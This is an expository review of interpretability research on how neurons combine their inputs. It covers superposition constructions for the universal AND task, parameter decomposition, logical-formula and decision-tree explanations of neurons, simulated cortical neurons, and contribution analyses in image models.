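*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposed a task called universal AND. A network receives m on/off inputs, only a few of which are on at a time, and has to compute the AND of every pair. It succeeds if, for each pair, some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations is close to 1 when both inputs are on and close to 0 otherwise, so no single neuron has to output the answer.

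The obvious solution is to give each pair its own neuron, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The activation is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and a reader can tell from the two contributions and the bias which combination the neuron detects. But this solution needs one neuron per pair of inputs, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs.

Hänni and colleagues showed that far fewer neurons are enough. In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 from each input in a small random subset, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a bias of −1. The neuron fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, one averages the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

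Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to each of 100 inputs with probability 0.1. Each neuron then has about ten inputs, any two inputs share about ten neurons, and any three share about one.

| Inputs on | The ten neurons shared by inputs 1 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | all output 1 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | nine output 1, one outputs 2 | 1.1 |
| 1, 3 | one outputs 1 | 0.1 |
| 3, 4 | usually none fires | about 0.01 |

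The errors come from neurons whose subsets happen to include other active inputs, and averaging reduces these errors. To keep the error at a given level, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it has to grow roughly as the square root of m.

Adler and Shavit proved a limit on such savings in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, a network that computes m′ outputs needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. This applies to designs that must work for any choice of pairs. Universal AND avoids the limit because it is a single fixed task, and the readout selects the pair using weights that do not count towards the size of the network.

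Inputs in superposition also change where the threshold should be. Suppose a step unit adds its readings of two properties, so the total is about 2 when both are present and at most about 1 otherwise. When k of m properties are present and k is tiny compared with m, the best threshold is close to 2 rather than halfway, at 1.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ball and the Box* that pairs with one or neither property present are far more numerous than pairs with both, so interference has more chances to push one of them over the threshold. Getting every pair right takes about 2k log m dimensions with the best threshold and about 8k log m with a threshold of 1.5.

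In the 1,000-neuron example, the weight search described earlier would find 45 minimal sufficient sets for a neuron with ten inputs, equivalent to the single rule "at least 2 of these 10". The rule is correct, but inputs 1 and 2 are only one of the 45 pairs, and the neuron's own weights don't distinguish them from the others. Finding that pair requires knowing which neurons the readout averages.

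### A solution that uses every neuron

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND to see whether they would learn this construction, but the networks learned a different one. The standard network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout layer for the pairs. Only three of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on at any time, so a network could get a low loss by always outputting 0. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three groups of pairs, those with neither, one or both inputs on, counted equally.

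In the trained networks, every neuron had a sizeable weight from every input. Each neuron's weights clustered around two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. About three quarters of the weights were positive, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

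| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B1: only input 1's positive | B2: only input 2's positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout averages the activations in each class and combines the averages as in the last column, which gives the AND. This still works when other inputs are on. If a third input is on along with inputs 1 and 2, it silences about a quarter of the neurons in class A and raises the rest to 0.35. The class average is then 0.26, the other classes are silent, and the result is 1.05. If input 1 is on with two inputs other than input 2, classes A and B1 have about the same average and cancel, while B2 and C are silent.

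The cancellation is only approximate, because each class contains a limited number of neurons with random weights. For s active inputs and d neurons, Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows as s²/d, compared with s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction. The dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active, because each answer averages over more neurons. These are rough estimates for large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the "sparse" construction would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs (using natural logarithms).

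The same design appeared at almost every network size, with more noise in smaller networks. It appeared even when there were enough neurons for each pair of inputs to have its own, probably because training included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation across neurons. It broke down when ten or more inputs were on, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by about 0.4 instead of computing their AND.

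Training the first layer mattered little. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, which increased the loss by only a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a wide enough layer of random weights makes every AND readable. Their readout counts a neuron positively if its weights from the two inputs have the same sign and negatively if the signs differ, the same pattern as A + C − B1 − B2.

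A single neuron's contributions reveal very little about any of this. With the typical weights above, if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on and all have positive weights, each contributes 0.1 and the bias adds 0.05, for an activation of 0.35. The neuron also has a simple firing rule. With three inputs on, it fires exactly when none of its 25 or so inhibitory inputs is among them. Both descriptions are exact, but neither is about pairs of inputs, even though a neuron with 75 positive and 25 negative weights counts towards the AND of 3,075 pairs and against the AND of the other 1,875.

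The readout also determines which function is computed. Newgas shows that a different combination of the same four classes, 20/3 × (B1 + B2 − 2C), gives "exactly one of inputs 1 and 2". Because of the parallelogram constraint, a single ordinary neuron cannot compute this function. The contributions to every neuron are the same whichever of the two functions the next layer reads.

### Reading combinations from shared codes

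If the combination is in the pattern across neurons, one can look for that pattern in the weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for it using only the signs of the weights and biases. According to their theory, called feature channel coding, two inputs that the network has to combine have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which serves as their shared code. Each neuron in the set has a negative bias that keeps it inactive when only one of the inputs is on, but not when both are. Different codes overlap, so each neuron belongs to several.

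One of their trained networks had 16 on/off inputs and 16 neurons. They randomly divided the inputs into eight pairs, such as 3 and 11 or 9 and 13. The network's task was to answer "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were on. True and false cases were equally likely in training.

To recover the pairs, one lists the neurons to which each input has a positive weight and looks for inputs with matching lists. For example, the two inputs in one pair both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The negative biases show that the neurons need both inputs. The two inputs in each of the eight pairs shared a code, so the first layer's weights were enough to recover the whole formula without running the network.

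The same weights are much less informative when examined one neuron at a time. If all eight codes had six neurons, each of the 16 neurons would belong to three codes on average. A neuron in three codes has six excitatory inputs, which form 15 pairs, and only three of these are in the formula. If the weights are similar, any of the 15 pairs makes the neuron fire. But a pair from the formula activates all six neurons in its code, while a pair that mixes two codes activates only the neurons those codes share.

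Matching the lists is easy here because each input has only one partner. An input with several partners would need several codes, and its list would mix them together. The approach would also find nothing in Newgas's networks, where every pair matters equally and the signs have no visible pattern. Overlap also limits the number of codes. In Adler, Alistarh and Shavit's tests, errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons.

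### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Signs alone are not enough when inputs vary in strength. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested a more general method on a small network with 50 ReLU neurons. It had 100 inputs between −1 and 1, few of them active at a time, and had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. A residual connection carries xᵢ past the neurons, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

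To find out which neurons take part in function i, one calculates for each neuron

(weight from input i to the neuron) × (weight from the neuron to output i)

This "neuron contribution" differs from the contributions discussed so far because it follows a path through the neuron and depends only on the weights. If the two weights on that path are 0.5 and 0.4, the neuron adds 0.2 to output i when input i is 1 and no other input is active. A neuron that computed one function perfectly by itself would contribute 1 to that function and 0 to the others. In the trained network, several neurons contributed to each function.

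Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Small auxiliary networks estimate how important each subcomponent is on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD scales down the subcomponents by random amounts, with larger reductions allowed for less important ones, and penalises any change in the network's output. It also penalises high importance scores, so a subcomponent scores highly only if the network's output depends on it.

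SPD divided the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. When a single input was active, only its own subcomponent was important. The neuron contributions calculated from the subcomponents closely matched those in the original network for all 100 functions. SPD thus recovered groups of weights that a list of one neuron's input contributions would not show, but it needed the right settings. Several subcomponents became important for the same input if the penalty on importance was too weak, and the subcomponents no longer reproduced the network's output well if it was too strong.

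Even knowing the task, Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure whether the output weights contained a separate mechanism for each of the 100 functions or one shared by all of them. SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single unit, while an earlier method had found about 100 separate ones. The researchers think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting.

The network's average loss was below 0.0833, the loss of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. This suggested that it was fitting more than 50 functions onto its neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to an unintended effect of the network's design. The network represents its inputs as random directions that are not quite at right angles, so the residual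 connection leaks a little of each input into the outputs for others. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting these leaks.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leaks, the networks no longer got a loss below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leaks returned to that loss as soon as training continued without them. SPD's match with the original weights is still good evidence that it can find structure spread over neurons, but not that the network computed 100 functions efficiently.

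Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network that does seem to have found one. They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well. With squared error, it still computed only half of them, and that solution had a fourth-power loss 28 times higher.

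Each input had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to five to seven neurons, which formed its code, and slightly negative weights to the rest. Each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the codes mattered, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations to the neurons in another input's code. The strongest output was then always the second input's. They also built networks from artificial codes with little overlap, and the best of these had a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network. Which inputs share a neuron is therefore largely arbitrary, so the 10 to 12 inputs with large weights to a neuron have no common meaning.

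### From small networks to language models

These networks prove by example that a neuron's contributions can be exact and still not reveal the combination that the network computes. This is a reason for caution with networks of any size. The small networks don't show whether large models spread their computations in these ways, and Newgas's post describes the evidence from real language models as indirect, with no solid example.

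The tasks also differ from language. Most have on/off inputs that are nearly independent, and in universal AND every pair of inputs matters equally. In text, properties vary in strength and occur together in regular patterns, and a model needs only some of the possible combinations. Newgas expects the two-valued weights not to appear outside toy models.

Even in small networks, a low average loss can be misleading. With 4,950 outputs, an error rate of 0.1% means about five wrong outputs per input, so a network could look accurate but make a mistake on almost every input. Li and colleagues warn about this, and add that networks trained on the all-pairs task need not use the mechanism described in the theory.

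Finding an AND in a large model's activations is also weak evidence that the model uses it, because random layers make ANDs readable too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one needs further evidence that later layers depend on the AND.

Methods that look for structure across neurons also work on real language models, although there is no list of known functions to check the results against. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a successor of SPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method found 9,972 active subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token position. Many were interpretable, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

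When only the important subcomponents were kept, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. A harder test used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The model's outputs were partly preserved after 20 steps of this search but destroyed after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but the failure shows that subcomponents that seem unnecessary can still have a large effect when weakened in certain combinations.

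## Predicting firing from recorded inputs

Nobody can measure the strength of every connection to a nerve cell in a living brain, and the weights of an artificial neuron often connect it to other neurons with no clear meaning. Researchers can instead record what was present on many occasions and how strongly the neuron responded, then fit a simple predictor to the records. The predictor's inputs can be anything a researcher can label, such as objects in a photograph or pieces on a board, so the result is often easier to read than a rule derived from weights. But the predictor depends on correlations in the recorded data, which may not reflect what makes the neuron fire.

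### Logical formulas over labelled concepts

An early method of this kind fits a logical formula to each neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, applied it to the last convolutional layer of an image network that recognises scenes. They used photographs with every pixel labelled from a set of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts, colours and scenes. They counted a neuron as active wherever in an image its activation was in its own top 0.5%.

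A formula's score is its intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels where the formula is true and the neuron is active) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

The score is 1 if the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, scores the results, and again keeps the best ten. Each round adds one concept, up to a chosen length.

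For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best three-concept formula scored 0.12 and the best ten-concept formula 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields and railings.

Over the whole layer, the mean score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and improved little after that. A score of 0.099 is still a loose fit, since a formula and a neuron that cover equally many pixels would have only 18% of their pixels in common. Mu and Andreas examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Some formulas combined existing labels to stand in for a missing one. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that seems to detect vertical rails, for which the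 photographs had no label.

Most of these formulas list alternatives and reveal little about which things must be present together. The search evaluates a formula one pixel at a time, so "dog AND ball" is true only at pixels with both labels. A formula therefore cannot express that a neuron needs a dog in one part of the image and a ball in another. AND mostly narrows a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

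Text does not have this limitation. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using the words in each sentence as concepts. One neuron tended to fire when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. Another fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and adding that word could make the model wrongly predict a contradiction. The neurons that formulas described best often followed shortcuts like these. The model was less accurate when those neurons fired, whereas the image network was more accurate when its well-described neurons fired.

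Keeping only ten formulas per round can miss the best one, because a good long formula may grow out of a mediocre short one. Checking every formula would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in Mu and Andreas's setting. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid most of this work by calculating an upper limit on the score any extension of a formula could reach. They discard a formula if its limit is below a score they have already found. Their method is the first to guarantee the best formula, and takes about as long as a thorough version of the older search. When concepts overlapped, between 10% and 40% of the older search's formulas were not the best available. The guarantee covers only the fit to the labelled images, so even the best formula may name concepts that the neuron does not use.

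### Weighted sums of concepts

These formulas keep only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, so they ignore nearly everything else it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether this matters in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

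| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% of activations has about eight times the average effect, but these images are so rare that together they account for very little of the total effect.

One response is to divide the activation range into several bands and find a formula for each, as in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). Oikarinen and Weng object that this produces about 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. They instead predict the activation itself as a weighted sum. For one neuron, the prediction begins

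2.78 × P(snowmobile) + 2.60 × P(ski) + 1.97 × P(sled) + …

where P is the probability that the image contains the concept. These probabilities come from existing labels or from a model trained to match images with text. A regression that favours small numbers of concepts first finds promising candidates. A second search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer helps enough. The neuron above responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker activations are often for dogs, which methods that examine only the strongest activations had missed.

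On new images, the predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The best earlier method that Oikarinen and Weng tested had a correlation of 0.19. They also replaced each neuron's activation with its predicted value and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. The predictions scored 0.073 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect. They did not test logical formulas in the same way, so the results do not show which kind of description is better.

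A weighted sum of concepts also cannot express that several must be present together. Suppose we fit one to the activation of the four-input ReLU neuron for all sixteen combinations of its inputs. The best fit has weights of 0.325, 0.275, 0.150 and −0.325 and a constant of −0.05, and it accounts for 41% of the variation. It predicts 0.375 when only inputs 2 and 3 are on, but the actual activation is 0. When only the first three are on, it predicts 0.7, but the actual activation is 1.7. The neuron is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so adding a ReLU to the predictor would allow an exact fit.

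### Decision trees for an Othello-playing model

A decision tree can represent joint requirements directly. It splits the recorded cases on one condition at a time and predicts, for each case, the average activation of its final group. For the four-input neuron, a tree could split on input 1, then on inputs 4, 2 and 3, and reproduce every activation exactly. Each path to a high activation is a rule whose conditions must all hold.

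Such a rule can contain conditions that the neuron does not need. One path in this tree is "input 1 on, input 4 off, input 2 off, input 3 on". The neuron would also fire with input 2 on, and the path includes "input 2 off" only because the tree splits on input 2 before input 3. If the tree is accurate, the conditions on such a path are sufficient for firing, but they may not be a minimal sufficient set.

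*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted trees to the neurons of a 25-million-parameter transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The model's input is only the sequence of moves, but earlier research had found that its internal activations represent the whole board.

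Singh and colleagues gave each tree the state of all 64 squares (mine, theirs or empty), the latest move, and the pieces it flipped. They used 6,000 games and allowed at most four splits along any path. To turn a tree into a rule, they sorted its final groups into those with high activation and those with low activation, wrote each path to a high group as an AND, and joined the paths with OR. They also merged conditions, so that "not theirs and not empty" became "mine". A path might require that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

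In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They fitted better than both a sparse weighted sum of the same board features and RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns if-then rules. The squares they selected also best matched those indicated by the neurons' input weights. The advantage over the weighted sum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sum had no threshold. As in the case of the four-input neuron, a plain sum can fit poorly even when the neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU.

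The limit of four splits excludes some real rules. For example, a move that traps three pieces in a row depends on five squares, but a path can test only four. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining neurons take part in computations spread over several neurons, or do not follow rules of this kind.

To check that the model uses what the rules describe, they replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the predictions of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations.

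In a second, more specific test, they chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares. Both patterns make a move there legal, but one runs along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of the patterns. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average in positions with that pattern, and by 0.031 in positions with the other. The difference was clearer without the 12 squares next to the centre. The probability then fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the matching pattern, compared with 0.8% of the others. But the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions with the matching pattern, so the model must have other ways to recognise these moves.

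### A weighted count for simulated cortical neurons

A neuron in the cerebral cortex receives thousands of inputs per second through synapses, the contact points spread over its branches, or dendrites. Its output is brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) looked for the simplest description of how these inputs produce a spike. They used detailed simulations because researchers cannot yet record every input to a neuron in a living animal.

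They studied how one cell type in the cortex of anaesthetised rats responds to the touch of a single whisker. Using recordings of other cells under the same conditions, they generated realistic inputs for touches of nine different whiskers. They fed these inputs to seven neuron models, which were based on the shapes of five real cells and had different electrical properties.

They first grouped the active synapses by type (excitatory or inhibitory), by distance from the cell body in steps of 50 micrometres, and by the time since they were active in steps of one millisecond. They then fitted weights to predict whether the neuron would spike at time t from the sum

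N(t) = Σ nₑ(τ, d) · aₑ(τ) · bₑ(d) + Σ nᵢ(τ, d) · aᵢ(τ) · bᵢ(d)

Here n is the number of synapses at distance d that were active τ milliseconds earlier, a is the weight for timing, and b is the weight for distance. The subscripts e and i stand for excitatory and inhibitory, and the sum covers the previous 80 milliseconds. If the neuron has just spiked, the model subtracts a penalty because it is then less excitable. A fitted curve converts the result into the probability of a spike.

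This has the same form as an artificial neuron's pre-activation followed by a nonlinearity, so one can split the total among sources of input. Bast and colleagues did this and found that the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, contributed first after a touch of the neuron's main whisker. When the surrounding whiskers were touched, certain cells in the deep cortex supplied most of the drive.

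For the neuron used to develop the method, the simple model matched the detailed simulation with an accuracy of 96.7%. Accuracy is the percentage of trials in which both models spiked at least once in the 25 milliseconds after the touch, or neither did. This was the highest accuracy among the seven neurons, which averaged 90.9% and had a low of 85.0%. These figures measure agreement with a simulation, not with spikes recorded from real cells.

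Bast and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a spike gets a higher score than one without. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common spikes are. For the first neuron, the area was 0.949 without the penalty and 0.990 with it. Across all seven neurons, the median during the peak response was 0.97.

The fitted weights also depend on when inputs arrive. Excitatory synapses count most if they were active about 4 milliseconds earlier, and inhibitory synapses if they were active about 9 milliseconds earlier. Both count less the further they are from the cell body, and for almost nothing beyond 500 micrometres. Since each input's weight fades with time, excitatory inputs have to arrive close together in time for their total to be large.

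Suppose an input's weight falls from 1 at its peak to 0.25 twenty milliseconds later. Ten inputs at the peak contribute 10, but if five of them arrive twenty milliseconds earlier, the total is only 6.25. No particular input is essential, much as any ten of twenty equal inputs can make a step unit fire, and additional inputs can make up for poor timing. When Bast and colleagues gave equal weight to all synapses active in the previous 50 milliseconds, the area under the curve fell to 0.959, so precise timing improved the prediction, but most of the accuracy remained without it.

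The seven neurons had similar weights despite their different shapes and electrical properties. Most of the differences in their responses came from differences in their inputs.

### Why another study needed a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, a detailed simulation of a rat neuron from the same layer of cortex. They got a good fit only with a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which had an area under the curve of 0.991. The 2021 journal version gives a range of five to eight layers.

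For a much simpler simulated neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold, their method needed only a network with a single hidden unit. The network learned positive weights for excitatory inputs and negative weights for inhibitory ones, although the inputs weren't labeled as either. The weights were closer to zero for older inputs.

The realistic neuron was harder to reproduce mainly because of its NMDA receptors. These pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on which of its neighbours are active. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the simplified neuron as well as the deep network had fitted the full one. The deep network's depth is an upper limit on what the full neuron requires, since training may have missed a shallower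 network that fits as well. Later simulations in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) suggest that human neurons are harder to reproduce than rat neurons.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested very different ranges of input. Beniaguev and colleagues used random inputs with widely varying rates to cover as many situations as possible, while Bast and colleagues used only the patterns that follow a whisker touch. A complicated function can be almost linear over a small range of inputs. For instance, the four-input neuron is exactly linear if inputs 1 and 2 are always on and input 4 is always off. Its activation is then 0.7, plus 1.0 if input 3 is on. The threshold matters again when the other inputs vary.

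The whisker study also found that without NMDA receptors, the simple sum predicted firing almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99999. The receptors gave synapses far from the cell body more influence and made inputs count for longer. The fitted weights reflect the average of these effects for one kind of stimulus, and there is no reason to expect the same weights in an animal that is awake and exploring. Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need different models, and theirs fails to predict bursts of several spikes, which are more common in awake animals.

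### Inputs that always occur together

A predictor fitted to recorded data can learn only from the input combinations in that data. Suppose that in the records of the four-input neuron, inputs 2 and 3 always match, and input 4 is never on. The neuron then fires exactly when the first three inputs are on, and at least four rules fit the records perfectly.

| Rule | Fits every record? | Prediction with only inputs 1 and 2 on |
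|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | fires |
| 1 and 3 | yes | silent |
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | silent |
| 1 and (2 or 3) | yes | fires |

The last rule is correct except that it omits the condition that input 4 must be off, but nothing in the data favours it over the others. Once a decision tree has split on input 2, splitting on input 3 does not improve its predictions, so the tree leaves input 3 out. A weighted sum fits equally well however the weight is divided between inputs 2 and 3. Testing the predictor on new records from the same source does not show which rule is right, because the two inputs occur together there as well.

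The problem is less severe if the inputs sometimes occur separately, but estimating their separate weights can still require a lot of data. If each of two inputs is on half the time and they agree in 99% of cases, you need about 25 times as many records to estimate their weights as precisely as you could for unrelated inputs.

The predictor may select something that is not an input to the neuron. A neuron that seems to detect water that is not blue might respond to rocks or foliage that often surround such water. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof. They had some further evidence in this case, because recolouring the water in a picture of a swimming hole changed the scene that several networks predicted. The Othello data also have gaps. The four central squares are occupied from the start of every game, so recording more games would not show how a neuron would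 respond if one of them were empty.

In the whisker study, a single touch activates many excitatory inputs at almost the same time. With only one whisker, it would be hard to tell whether a spike required input from both the thalamus and the deep cortical cells, or whether either alone was enough. Using nine whiskers helps because the thalamus contributes little when a surrounding whisker moves.

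Experiments on living rats provide more direct evidence. In *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which researchers silenced the deep cortical cells in the area belonging to one surrounding whisker. As simulations had predicted, the recorded neurons stopped responding to that whisker but still responded to others. The neurons' response to that whisker therefore depended on the silenced cells, which correlated recordings alone could not have established.

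## Reading contributions inside trained models

Every weight and activation in an artificial network is available, so researchers can calculate contributions directly instead of inferring them from correlations. Interpreting them is harder, because a contribution's meaning depends on what the neuron or feature behind it represents. Researchers first interpreted contributions in image models, where many neurons respond to something recognisable. In language models, they have mostly had to replace the neurons with features before doing so.

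### Car, curve and dog detectors

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They worked out what neurons in neighbouring layers responded to, then read the weights between them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one for each relative position. An earlier neuron can therefore excite a later one from one position and inhibit it from another.

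One neuron in a later middle layer responds to cars. Its inputs include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of the area it covers and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. The weights thus encode an arrangement of parts, but which parts must be present together also depends on the bias.

Olah and colleagues had stronger evidence for their account of the network's curve detectors. These neurons receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. A simpler detector with a similar orientation has positive weights along the shape of the curve, and detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron at every point along it. To check this account, they set all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. The account is still incomplete, because the real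 neurons also have many smaller weights that nobody has explained. The published weights are also often products of two successive steps that ignore the ReLU between them, so contributions calculated from them would not be exact.

The network has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each group inhibits the other. Neurons in a later layer receive excitatory input from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way.

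In the next layer, the network spreads the car detector's signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, which is an example of superposition. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 different connections.

### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Most methods for interpreting a neuron start from the images that activate it most, which reveal little about its inhibitory inputs. Images that push its pre-activation far below zero are not much more informative, because ReLU turns every negative value into 0. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found that in the later layers of InceptionV1, these images seem to have no sensible relation to the images that excite the same neuron. In an experiment, people could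 learn to predict one set from the other for the first layer but not for later ones.

Hamblin and colleagues instead looked for "tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time. The four-input neuron is in this state when all its inputs are on. Its output is 0, the same as when no inputs are on, but here the neuron would have fired without the inhibition.

To find such images, they used gradient times input to calculate contributions from an earlier layer, and added up the positive and negative ones separately. The two sums may not add up to the full pre-activation, partly because of the biases, so they tested the method on the class scores of several image models. The total of the contributions correlated almost perfectly with the true score for most of the internal layers, but much less well for the pixels.

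For one of the curve detectors, some photographs produced only excitation. Others produced only inhibition, usually from curves with the opposite orientation, and plain patches of colour produced neither. In some of the tense images, which produced both, excitation and inhibition came from different places, such as one curve with the right orientation and another with the wrong one. In other tense images, both came from the same place through different earlier neurons, and Hamblin and colleagues found these harder to interpret.

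Superposition can produce the same pattern without any meaningful inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six inputs, which takes 12 hidden ReLU neurons to do exactly. With 12 neurons, each input contributed only to its own output. In networks with 10, 8 or 6 neurons, inputs also made positive and negative contributions to one another's outputs, and these largely cancelled. A tense image may therefore contain nothing relevant to the neuron, in which case the inhibition only corrects for interference between properties that share neurons.

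### Hidden neurons that contribute together

One can also calculate contributions in the other direction, from hidden neurons to the network's output. A neuron can be highly active and have no effect on the output, or even lower the score of the class that the network chooses. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, introduced a method called CODEC that finds groups of neurons with similar patterns of contributions. For an image classifier, it has four steps:

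1. Choose a single number to explain, usually the score of the network's top-ranked class.
2. Use Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each hidden neuron contributed to that number on each image. In a convolutional network, add up the contributions of each filter over all positions, so that each filter has one value per image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these values from a small number of "modes". Each mode is a set of filters that tend to contribute together.
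4. Trace the contributions of a mode's main filters back to the pixels, to see which parts of the image they depend on.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50 using 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth. In early layers, filters with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relationship weakened in later layers. One possible explanation is that edges and textures are strongly correlated across an image, so early filters have to contribute with both signs to remove the redundancy.

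The modes were often recognisable. Two modes associated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other things. Modes built from contributions corresponded to particular classes more closely than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder never saw the class labels, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Each contribution was to the score of the class the network had chosen, so the contributions already contained information about the class.

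They also removed filters to check whether the modes had a causal role. Removing the 2% of filters that mattered most in two modes for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected other classes. The same kind of test worked less well on a vision transformer.

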